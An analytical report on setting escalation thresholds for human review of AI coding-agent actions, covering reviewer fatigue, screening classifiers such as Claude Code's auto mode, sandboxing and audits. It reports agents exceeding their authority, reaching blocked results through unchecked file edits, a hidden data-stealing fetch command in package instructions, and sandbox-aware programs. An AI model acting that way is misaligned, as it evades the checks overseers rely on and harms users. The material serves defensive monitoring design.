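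A team deciding whether to lower its threshold should apply this test to the additional flags alone. In the 100,000-action example, the detector with a 1% false-positive rate raises 1,009 flags a day, 9 of them true. Suppose a stricter threshold gives 70% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, so that 7 of 107 flags are true. The longer queue adds 902 flags, only 2 of them true, for a precision of 0.22%. This is a quarter of the longer queue's average precision but still twice the break-even point. If the reviewer catches half of the harmful actions in both queues, the extra reviews cost $4,510 a day and save $10,000.

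### Worth reviewing but too rare to hold attention

At 0.1% precision, a reviewer who handles 100 flags a day sees a harmful action about once every ten working days, and would probably not keep catching half of them. Players of the airport-screening game found only 27% of the illegal items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. At that catch rate, the break-even precision would be 0.19%, so reviewing flags at 0.1% precision would no longer be worth the money.

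Reviewing the 1,009 flags in the longer queue costs $5,045 a day. This prevents $45,000 in daily losses if the reviewer catches 50% of harmful actions, but only $4,500 if the reviewer catches 5%, in which case the company would save money by reviewing nothing.

The catch rate therefore has to be a function of what the reviewer sees. Writing *N* for the number of flags,

**harmful actions stopped = N × P × C(P, N)**

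Lowering the threshold increases *N* × *P*, the number of true flags, but the lower precision and higher volume could each reduce *C* enough to cancel the gain.

Data from ordinary code review are consistent with a decline. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports on 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code submitted by AI agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, the share they approved rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share for which they requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The median reviewer did only 17 reviews, so tiredness is an unlikely cause. Reviewers may have come to expect acceptable code and looked less closely, but the agents may also have improved, or people may have learned which tasks to give them.

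A high volume of prompts can also end review altogether, reducing the catch rate to zero. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, some users allow every action to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

### Two queues from one detector

Suppose the reviewer catches 17% of harmful actions in the shorter queue and 5% in the longer one. Those were the catch rates of Anthropic's testers early in a session and after 50 or more prompts, respectively. The rates are only illustrative here, because nobody has measured how well people review either queue.

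| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a day | 1,009 | 107 |
| True flags a day | 9 | 7 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 6.5% |
| Assumed reviewer catch rate | 5% | 17% |
| Harmful actions stopped a day | 0.45 | 1.19 |

The longer queue contains more harmful actions, but the reviewer stops fewer in total. It would be better again if the reviewer caught more than 1.19 ÷ 9, or about 13%, of its harmful actions. The two additional true flags are therefore worth having only if the catch rate is less than 22% lower, in relative terms, than on the shorter queue.

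The cost of reviewing makes the requirement stricter. At the earlier prices, the longer queue has the larger net benefit only if its catch rate is above 18%, compared with 17% for the shorter queue. At catch rates this low, the additional 902 reviews would lose money even if attention didn't decline.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the longer queue, because a reviewer with 107 flags also reviews flags after the fiftieth. If the catch rate were 17% for the first 50 flags and 5% after that in both queues, the reviewer would stop 0.74 harmful actions a day in the shorter queue and 0.50 in the longer one.

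Whether adding reviewers helps depends on the cause of the decline. If the cause is volume, a company could divide the 1,009 flags among 20 people. Each would review about 50, and together they would stop about 1.5 harmful actions a day, which is more than a single reviewer stops with the shorter queue. If the cause is low precision, dividing the queue won't help, because each person will still find only one true flag in 112.

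With either queue, at least 88% of the day's ten harmful actions get through. Blocking all 107 flagged actions without review would stop seven of the ten, and would be better than either queue unless blocking a harmless action cost more than roughly $590.

### Turan's tiring reviewer

Turan put a specific fatigue curve into this kind of calculation. The simulated reviewer's reliability at the *n*th review is

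**r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − capacity))**

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is 50% at the fiftieth review and 20% from the sixty-fifth onwards.

Turan labelled 125 coding-agent actions by hand: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. The simulation counts the last two groups, 83 actions in all, as dangerous. Fixed rules scored the clear cases, and a language model scored the ambiguous ones. Turan then varied the threshold above which an action went to the reviewer.

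| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety therefore rises with the escalation rate up to a point and then falls. Turan also calculated the best policy for a reviewer who never makes mistakes. With a penalty of 50 for missing an action that should be blocked and 1 for a false alarm, that policy was to escalate almost everything.

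The inverted U follows from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges. If the reviewer's reliability never fell, escalating more actions would never reduce the number of dangerous ones stopped. When dangerous actions are spread randomly through the queue, the number stopped equals precision multiplied by the reviewer's total attention, which is the sum of *r*(*n*) over all reviews. With a capacity of 25, the first 65 reviews are equivalent to about 49 at full attention, and each later review adds only 0.2. Escalating all 125 actions instead of 80 therefore adds the equivalent of 9 fully attentive reviews, but spreads the reviewer's total attention over 45 more actions.

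Under the same curve, with a capacity of 25, the reviewer in the running example would stop 3.7 harmful actions a day in the shorter queue and 2.1 in the longer one. The reviewer would stop more in the longer queue only if they stayed perfect for about 710 reviews.

Turan's simulation has no cry-wolf effect, since the reviewer tires just as fast whether the flags are true or false. Two thirds of the actions Turan uses are dangerous. The labels are also debatable. Agreement among the three language-model personas was only 0.52, and their majority verdict matched Turan's own label 74% of the time. Turan adds that someone could exploit a tired reviewer, which is another reason to keep routine actions out of the queue.

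### FALCON: deciding when a tired person should decide

Turan's threshold is fixed for the whole session. A system could instead track how much work a person has done and save their attention for the cases that need it. In machine learning, "learning to defer" means training a system to choose whether a model or a person makes each decision. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called FALCON that accounts for fatigue.

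FALCON has two inputs at each step: the current case and *n*, the number of cases the person has already decided. The simulated person's accuracy first rises as they warm up:

**w(n) = w₀ + (w₁ − w₀) × (n ÷ a)²**

After *a* cases it declines along an S-shaped curve:

**w(n) = w₂ + (w₁ − w₂) ÷ (1 + exp(s × (n − m)))**

Here *w₀* is the starting accuracy, *w₁* the peak and *w₂* the floor. The decline is centered on case *m*, and *s* sets how steep it is.

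FALCON learns by trial and error. It earns a point for each correct decision, whether the model or the person made it, and *n* rises by one only when the person decides. Zhang and colleagues set upper and lower limits on how many cases go to the person, and the penalty for breaking a limit increases each time FALCON breaks one during training. Because each case sent to the person makes later ones harder for them, FALCON can learn to handle an easy case itself so that the person is less tired when a difficult one arrives.

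FALCON had a better overall score than four earlier methods on each of four sets of images. The table gives results for one set, photographs in 100 categories, with the methods trained and tested on the same fatigue pattern. The scores are percent accuracy, averaged over every way of dividing the work between person and model.

| Simulated person | FALCON | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate | 79.6 | 78.8 |
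| Tires at a normal rate | 76.9 | 73.1 |
| Tires quickly | 72.4 | 67.4 |

Tracking fatigue made little difference when people tired only slightly, and the people in these tests were simulated. For a more realistic test, Zhang and colleagues simulated a person who followed a published curve for radiologists, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. FALCON still did best, but the simulated person was classifying images of colon tissue rather than reading mammograms.

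The same curve can be applied to the two queues. If a reviewer caught 78% of the harmful actions in the shorter queue and 66% in the longer one, they would stop 5.5 a day with the shorter queue and 5.9 with the longer. Escalating more would therefore be better if the catch rate declined as gently as the radiologists' did, at least if it fell no further over 1,009 flags than theirs did over 100 mammograms.

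FALCON would need changes before it could manage an agent's flags. Its reward is the same for every correct answer, so when 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, approving everything would score 99.99%. It assumes that every case is equally tiring and that people recover only between sessions. It also has to settle each case immediately, but a paused action can often wait until the reviewer has rested.

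### DeCCaF: assigning flags under a daily limit

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) treat each person's capacity as a fixed limit in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. Their system, DeCCaF, assigns fraud alerts to a team. One model estimates how likely an alert is to be fraud, and a second predicts whether a particular analyst would judge it correctly. The second model learns from past decisions, even if only one analyst saw each alert. Both models give more weight to the more serious kind of error in training.

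A solver then takes a batch of alerts, such as a day's worth, and looks for the assignment with the highest total probability of correct decisions. Each alert goes to exactly one analyst or to the model, and nobody gets more than their limit. The solver assigns the whole batch at once because otherwise the best analyst's quota could fill up with cases that a colleague would have handled just as well.

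Alves and colleagues tested the assignment method DeCCaF on synthetic bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, with nine simulated analysts. A screening model raised alerts with a precision of about 11% or 6%, depending on how many it was allowed. In one of the two main scenarios, a wrongly rejected customer counted as 5.7% of a missed fraud. Rejecting every applicant flagged in that scenario produced errors equivalent to 4.8 missed frauds per 100 alerts. Random assignment reduced this to 4.0 and DeCCaF to 3.4. Over all six scenarios, DeCCaF reduced weighted errors by an average of 8.4%. It clearly beat the earlier assignment method in five of them, and the sixth was inconclusive.

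For an agent, a similar system could send table deletions to a database administrator and changes in build scripts to the developer who maintains them. A team couldn't use it to work out how many flags are too many, because the simulated analysts are as accurate on their last alert of the day as on their first.

Precision doesn't affect attention in either system. The person in FALCON tires only with volume, and the analysts in DeCCaF don't tire. A designer could add the share of recent flags that were true as another input to FALCON, but would first need to know how strongly that share affects real reviewers' attention.

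### Three kinds of target

A team could set its escalation threshold based on how much review is worth, how people respond to false alarms, or how many flags its reviewers can handle.

| Target | How a team would set it | Result in the running example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even | Cost of a review ÷ (catch rate × loss) | 0.1% precision at a 50% catch rate, 1% at a 5% catch rate | Needs a catch rate that itself depends on precision |
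| Behavioral | Lowest precision at which reviewers still check | Perhaps 10% to 30% for busy reviewers | Rests mainly on students in a simulator |
| Capacity-based | Most flags a reviewer can check properly | 60 flags a day, which gives 12% precision | Ignores whether reviewers expect flags to be false |

The behavioral range comes from the control-room participants with an additional task, who ignored most alarms at 10% precision and mainly checked them at 30%. The 0.70 crossover measures reliability, so it isn't a minimum precision. The "choice threshold" isn't one either, because it is the point above which people trust the alarm enough to stop checking.

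To set a capacity-based target, Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, risk level and period. When the load exceeds that limit, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. They suggest tracking how long reviewers spend on each request and how many planted errors they catch, but they don't propose a number for the limit. Jarmak argues that someone must convert an error rate into the expected number of cases for people to review before it can serve as an operating policy.

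The conversion is simple. If agents propose *M* actions a day, the limit requires

**M × (bR + (1 − b)F) ≤ number of reviewers × flags each can check**

where *b* is the base rate, *R* recall and *F* the false-positive rate. Suppose one reviewer can check 60 flags a day properly, and the detector still has 70% recall. Then 7 flags are true and at most 53 can be false, so the false-positive rate must be no higher than 0.053%. If the detector can't manage that with 70% recall, the team has to accept lower recall or find another reviewer.

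At this limit, precision is 12%. If harmful actions were ten times rarer, precision would be 1.2% with the same reviewer and 60 flags. No single precision can suit both companies, even if their reviewers are equally capable.

The other two targets vary at least as much. Break-even precision changes by a factor of 1,000 between a $100 loss and a $100,000 one. The precision people will tolerate depends on what else they have to do and how easily they can check an alarm. Nurses still answered the most serious alarms quickly when only 0.4% of all alarms needed action.

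### Choosing a threshold now

Reviewer capacity is the most practical place to start, because a team can observe when its reviewers are rushing. The team could limit the number of flags so that reviewers have time to check each one, then escalate those with the highest expected loss, which is the probability of harm multiplied by its cost. A 1% chance of losing $100,000 should come before a 20% chance of losing $1,000. Choosing flags this way can lower precision while making review more valuable, so precision shouldn't be the only goal.

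The team could then measure the catch rate with planted cases and see whether the least valuable flags in the queue still justify the effort of reviewing them. It should try the longer queue for a while before raising the limit. If the number of true flags would rise from 7 to 9, the change is worth keeping only if the catch rate stays above 78% of its old value, or somewhat higher to justify the additional reviews.

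If reviewers have other work, it is sensible to aim provisionally for about three true flags in ten. If fewer than one in ten are true, a team should assume, until its own measurements show otherwise, that people will ignore many flags. Dedicated reviewers who can see the relevant evidence at once may do well at much lower precision. These figures are extrapolations from laboratory work, and no experiment has tested them on people who review agents' actions. The 30% target may also be unattainable. In the running example, reaching it at 70% recall requires a false-positive rate of about 0.016%, a sixth of the rate that produced the 107-flag queue.

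### Varying precision and volume separately

It is still unclear whether reviewers would benefit more from higher precision or from fewer flags, because precision and volume changed together in both the control-room simulation and Anthropic's test. An experiment with four groups could separate their effects.

| | 40 flags a day | 200 flags a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% precision | 1 harmful action a day | 5 harmful actions a day |
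| 25% precision | 10 harmful actions a day | 50 harmful actions a day |

Participants would review flags alongside other tasks for a working week, since people seem to tolerate false alarms better when they have nothing else to do. The flagged actions would be planted, so approving one would do no damage. At the end of each day, participants would learn how many of their flagged actions had been harmful, but not which ones they had missed. Without the count, someone who overlooked most of the harmful actions in a precise queue might conclude that the queue was imprecise.

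The groups with 25% precision would see many more harmful actions, and some of those might be easier to spot. To keep the comparison fair, each day everyone would see one identical harmful action at the same time. The main result would be the percentage of these actions that each group rejected. All the harmless flags should come from the same pool.

The researchers should also record how often reviewers reject harmless actions, whether they open the evidence, and how long they take. Rejections of harmless actions would show whether a lower catch rate comes from reviewers being worse at telling harmful actions from harmless ones or more reluctant to reject anything. Timings would help distinguish hurried reviewers from those who had time to check the evidence and didn't.

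To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 40%, the experiment would need about 97 independent judgments in each group. Each person would make five judgments, which aren't independent. If those judgments had a correlation of 0.2, each group would need about 35 people, or 140 in all. Detecting a fall from 17% to 13%, the difference on which the choice between the two queues in the running example depends, would take about 1,800 people in all.

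If precision matters more, companies should spend on better detectors. If volume matters more, they should hire more reviewers or give each one fewer flags. If the catch rate drops only in the group with many flags and low precision, improving either one would help. A company could run a smaller version of the experiment on its own reviewers by randomly varying each person's daily limit and planting the same number of harmful actions at every limit. Planted cases raise precision, so the company would also need to add harmless flags to keep it the same.

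## Screening flags before they reach a person

The longer queue in the running example receives 1,009 flags a day, 9 of them true. A company can put a second automated check, called a screener, between the detector and the reviewer. The screener either clears each flag, which lets the action run, or passes it to the reviewer.

If the screener passes on 80% of true flags and 2% of false ones, the reviewer gets 7.2 true flags and 20 false ones a day, and precision rises from 0.9% to about 26%. But recall, the share of harmful actions that reach a person, falls from 90% to 72% because the screener drops 20% of the true flags.

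| | True flags a day | False flags a day | Precision | Harmful actions that reach the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screener | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 90% |
| Screener passes 2% of false flags | 7.2 | 20 | 26% | 72% |
| Screener passes 20% of false flags | 7.2 | 200 | 3.5% | 72% |

The odds form of Bayes' rule works here too:

**odds after screening = odds before × (share of true flags kept ÷ share of false flags kept)**

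The first screener multiplies the odds by 40 and the second by 4. A company might get the second result if the screener and the detector make mistakes on the same cases. For example, a language model that reads the same command as the detector may flag it because of the same unfamiliar path. Developers therefore need to test a screener on the detector's flags, because the screener's error rate on ordinary actions could be much lower.

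A screener adds a third factor to the system catch rate, the share of true flags it keeps. If it keeps 80% of them, the system catch rate improves only if the reviewer's catch rate rises by more than a quarter. At the illustrative reviewer catch rates of 5% for the long queue and 17% for the short one, the reviewer would stop 1.2 harmful actions a day with the first screener, up from 0.45 without it.

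Security centers usually allow far fewer misses. Ndichu and colleagues say the aim is to remove as many alerts as possible while suppressing fewer than about 2% of the true ones. They reason that a suppressed attack can do unlimited damage, while a false alarm only takes up an analyst's time. But false alarms may also lower reviewers' catch rate, the share of true flags they recognize. A cautious screener that kept 98% of true flags and 10% of false ones would leave 8.8 true flags and 100 false ones. The stricter screener would still stop more harm if reviewers' catch rate were at least 23% higher, in relative terms, on the flags it passed on.

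### How Claude Code's auto mode checks an action

Auto mode is a well-documented example of automated screening for agents, and Anthropic now makes it the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code. It selects actions for checking by their type rather than by the agent's uncertainty. Read-only tools and edits inside the project folder skip the check. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, a language model instructed to judge whether the user authorized the action.

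The classifier receives the user's messages and the exact commands the agent proposes. Anthropic leaves out the agent's own explanations, because a persuasive one could lead to a bad decision, and the results of earlier commands, which might contain an attacker's instructions. But without this information, if the agent tries to cancel job "abc123", the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent looked up from one it invented.

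The check has two stages. In the first, the model answers yes or no without reasoning and leans toward blocking. If it flags the action, the same model gets the same input again and reasons before it decides. Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data thefts missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
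|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

According to these figures, the second stage keeps about 89% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones, which multiplies the odds that a flag is true by about 19. More careful reasoning can evidently help even when the input is the same.

The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so its 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude harmful actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. In one case, it treated a user's request to "Clean up the PR" as permission to force-push (overwrite the project's shared history).

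Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands that Anthropic showed to testers (89.0%). The testers rejected 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 6 of the 116 it allowed (5%), so they tended to miss the same commands as auto mode. If the testers had also reviewed every command auto mode allowed, the share stopped would have risen only to 89.6%.

Among the real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained serious unrequested harm. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

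### Independent tests

Outside researchers have found that auto mode performs much worse on harder cases. In April 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues gave Claude Code 128 requests, many of which left the target or scope unclear (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026). One request was to cancel a user's stale jobs in a queue that also held other people's jobs with similar names. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of the unauthorized ones.

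It blocked 19% of unauthorized actions and 20% of authorized ones, so a block on this test was no evidence that the agent had exceeded its authority.

Part of the problem was that file edits inside the project folder skip the classifier. These edits made up 93 of the 253 actions, and 51 of them were unauthorized. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the file that listed them instead. The classifier still missed 70% of the unauthorized actions and blocked 32% of the authorized ones among the 160 it did check. Permitted and forbidden targets often differed only in their name or owner, and the classifier doesn't receive the command results that would show who owns what.

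Higher stakes made the classifier stricter but not much better at choosing which actions to block. When the researchers moved the same kinds of task from a low-impact to a high-impact setting, false blocks rose from 9% to 35%, while misses fell only from 88% to 75%.

Ji and colleagues chose these cases to be difficult and warn against comparing their results with Anthropic's 17%. A language model labelled the actions, though a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since April.

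In a second test, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) evaluated auto mode's design apart from Anthropic's models by using other companies' models as both the agent and the classifier. Of 682 tasks in which an ordinary request could lead to damage, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 19.7% when nothing checked the agent's commands. Of 102 tasks with the damage hidden inside a program the user had asked the agent to run, 62.7% ended in harm with auto mode and 71.6% without checks. The unchecked agent ran in different software, so these comparisons are approximate.

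### A false alarm that costs a retry

At its published error rates, auto mode would block about 408 actions a day in the running example, of which only 8 would be harmful, a precision of 2%. A person who had to review all 408 would face the usual fatigue from false alarms.

When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, it usually gives the agent a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach, rather than asking a person. It starts asking a person to approve actions only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If the agent is running unattended when it reaches either limit, the session ends.

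This makes false alarms much cheaper. At $5 a review, 400 false alarms a day would cost $2,000 and take up a lot of reviewers' attention. If each one instead triggers a retry that uses 10 cents' worth of computing, they cost $40 and take up no attention. For a harmful action that would cost $10,000, the break-even precision falls to 0.001%, provided that blocking the action reliably prevents the harm. A detector that is too imprecise to be useful for prompting reviewers can therefore still be worth using to trigger retries.

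The few prompts that reach a person should also be more informative. If the classifier wrongly blocked a random 0.4% of actions, three false blocks in a row would happen about once in 16 million tries. Most prompts should therefore come from agents that keep attempting actions the classifier blocks. Some of those agents will be doing legitimate work that the classifier keeps misclassifying, and Anthropic hasn't published the share of these prompts that are justified.

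Retries after a block can fail. In tests by Ji and colleagues, when the classifier blocked legitimate service restarts, the agent tried the services one at a time, which led to more false blocks. An agent could also get the forbidden result by making a file edit that the classifier never checks. Users may not notice either problem, since most blocks don't interrupt them.

The number of blocks is weak evidence of how much harm the classifier prevents. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, included a block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block, so false blocks alone could produce Gusto's figure.

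Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. One Gusto engineer Vorwerck interviewed verifies each action by hand when a session touches live systems. A company can enforce this practice with rules that always require a person's approval for certain actions. Anthropic says Claude Code applies such rules before the classifier. Because they prompt for every matching action, the prompts will rarely concern anything harmful, but there should be few enough of them for someone to read properly.

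### Context about permission and consequences

Many false flags are benign triggers, which a screener can clear only if it knows what the user permitted. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 1,215 access requests, each with a complete written policy and the facts needed to apply it. Qwen3.5-27B, a model anyone can download, wrongly approved 1 of 448 forbidden requests and wrongly denied 10 of 767 permitted ones. A screener that did as well on the day's 1,009 flags would send the reviewer all 9 true flags and about 13 false ones.

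Users seldom give an agent complete instructions. Anthropic's classifier missed dangerous actions mostly because it had to infer permission from vague remarks, and a screener that sees more of the same conversation might only misread more of them.

Jing and colleagues also tried requiring a second model to approve whatever Qwen had approved. This removed Qwen's one wrong approval but also blocked 171 permitted requests, so the share of blocks that were correct fell from 98% to 71%. A second check raises precision when it can clear the first one's flags, but may lower it when it can only add blocks.

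Knowing whether an action is reversible helps with a different group of false flags, those where the agent may be wrong but the mistake wouldn't matter. But the command alone often doesn't show whether it is reversible. Wu and colleagues give the example of `make clean`, which runs whatever cleanup steps the project's build file defines. It deletes temporary files in one project, but the source code and its history in another.

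Anthropic has started to supply some of this information. The classifier's input now includes what the project's version control system has and hasn't stored when a command could discard unsaved work, and whether the destination is public when a command would upload data. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks before and after Anthropic added context of this kind, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

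More context isn't always enough. Wu and colleagues found this with the 102 tasks that hid the damage inside a program, each of which had a harmless version with the same request and command.

| What the checking model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
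| The conversation and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The last row shows their own system, Caper. It saves a copy of the agent's isolated environment, runs the command there, and gives the checking model a short report of what changed. If the model approves, the changes stay. If it doesn't, Caper restores the copy and tells the agent why. This took about three seconds per command.

A model given the predicted effects of commands prevented as much harm as one given the observed effects, but it was too uncertain to approve harmless commands. An uncertainty flag has the same weakness, since it marks a prediction that might be wrong. Running the command in a safe environment shows what it actually does, so the prediction is no longer needed.

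Caper blocked the harmful command in 84% of dangerous tasks and blocked 1% of the twins. As a screener in the running example, it would leave 7.6 true flags and 10 false ones, a precision of 43%. But the 1% comes from a single case, and the true rate could be as high as 5%, which would lower precision to about one in eight. Caper also observes only one run of each command, and an attacker could write a program that does nothing harmful when it detects a sandbox.

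### Merging flags and reviewing plans

A system can give reviewers fewer decisions without discarding any flags by merging those with a common cause. Ndichu and colleagues describe DeepCASE, which groups security alerts by the events that preceded them so that analysts can label a whole group at once. Its developers reported that it reduced workload by 90%. In the earlier example, merging 1,009 flags into 59 cases raised precision from 0.9% to 15%.

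Merging related flags into one case means that a single wrong decision can approve every action in it. A case might contain 19 harmless deletions and one harmful deletion, and a reviewer who looked at only the first few would probably approve them all. Showing the most destructive action first would reduce that risk. Merging also works poorly when an agent pauses at its first flag, because it hasn't raised the related flags yet.

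Reviewing an agent's plan for a task lets a person judge the task's actions together, before they happen. Suppose the day's 100,000 actions belong to 1,000 tasks, and the ten harmful ones are in ten different tasks. Reviewing every plan takes 1,000 decisions, about as many as reviewing the unscreened queue, and 1% of the plans will lead to harm. However, the reviewer can catch a harmful step only if it is visible in the plan. If it is visible in only two of the ten plans, the reviewer is looking for 2 cases in 1,000.

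An approved plan may be more useful to a screener than an instruction like "clean up the PR". If the plan names the folders to delete, the screener can check each command against it. The wrong profile path would then stand out because nobody had approved deleting that folder.

### Actions that need no flag

Some actions can do no lasting damage because of where they run. In a sandbox that holds only a copy of the project, a command to delete the user's profile would fail because the profile isn't there. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommends isolated environments even with the classifier on.

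Sandboxing some actions can improve the precision of flags on the rest. Suppose the sandbox covers 90,000 of the day's actions and prevents harm from five of the ten harmful ones. The same detector, applied to the other 10,000 actions, raises about 100 false flags and 4.5 true ones. Precision rises from 0.9% to 4.3%, and the reviewer's workload falls by 90%.

Developers have to configure isolation for each new capability, and many tasks need access to a network or a live system. Nobody can take back data once it leaves the sandbox. Wu and colleagues also tested YoloFS, which stages an agent's file changes and lets the agent undo them. With YoloFS, 21.2% of the 682 ordinary tasks ended in harm, slightly more than with no check. They point out that undoing file changes can't recover a password the agent has already sent.

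In an August 2026 blog post, the software developer Simon Willison describes an attack that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop. A software package's instructions tell the agent to fetch some files before it runs the tests. The command looks routine, but the program that fetches the files steals data. Willison would rather run agents without access to anything they could use to cause harm.

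### Auditing what the screener clears

When the screener clears a flag on a harmful action, no person sees that action. In the running example, this happens 1.8 times a day. Without screening, those actions would have reached a reviewer, but a reviewer with a 5% catch rate would have stopped only about one every eleven days.

The greater loss from screening may be information about the actions that the reviewer no longer sees. If a model update made the screener clear more harmful actions, the reviewer would get fewer flags, and the company might mistake that for an improvement.

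A company can respond by having people audit a random sample of what the screener cleared. The auditors are too late to prevent harm, but they can look at the results, and a missing folder is easier to recognize than a command that might delete one. If a share *h* of the cleared flags is harmful, the number of audits needed for a 95% chance of including at least one is roughly

**3 ÷ h**

The screener clears 982 flags a day, of which 1.8 are harmful, so *h* is 0.18% and the team needs about 1,600 audits. At 30 a day, that takes almost eight weeks. If auditors recognize only half of the harmful actions they see, it takes twice as long. One case is also too few to estimate the screener's miss rate well. To tell reliably whether the screener clears 20% of true flags or only 10%, the team would need about 11,000 audits, which would take a year at the same pace.

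Auditing everything that a system like auto mode allows would be much harder. At its published error rates, it would allow 99,592 actions a day, of which 1.7 would be harmful, and the team would need about 175,000 audits for a 95% chance of including a harmful one.

Auditors can find harm sooner by sampling the riskiest actions more heavily. If 100 of the 982 cleared flags concern irreversible actions, and these include 1.6 of the 1.8 harmful ones, about 190 audits from that group would give a 95% chance of including a harmful action. The team should still sample some of the other flags, and weight the results accordingly, in case it has misjudged which actions are reversible.

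Planted test cases are a faster way to measure the screener's miss rate. If it forwards all 300 planted harmful actions to a reviewer, its miss rate on actions like those is probably below 1%. But planted cases cover only the kinds of harm the team thought of, so the team still needs some random audits to find the others.
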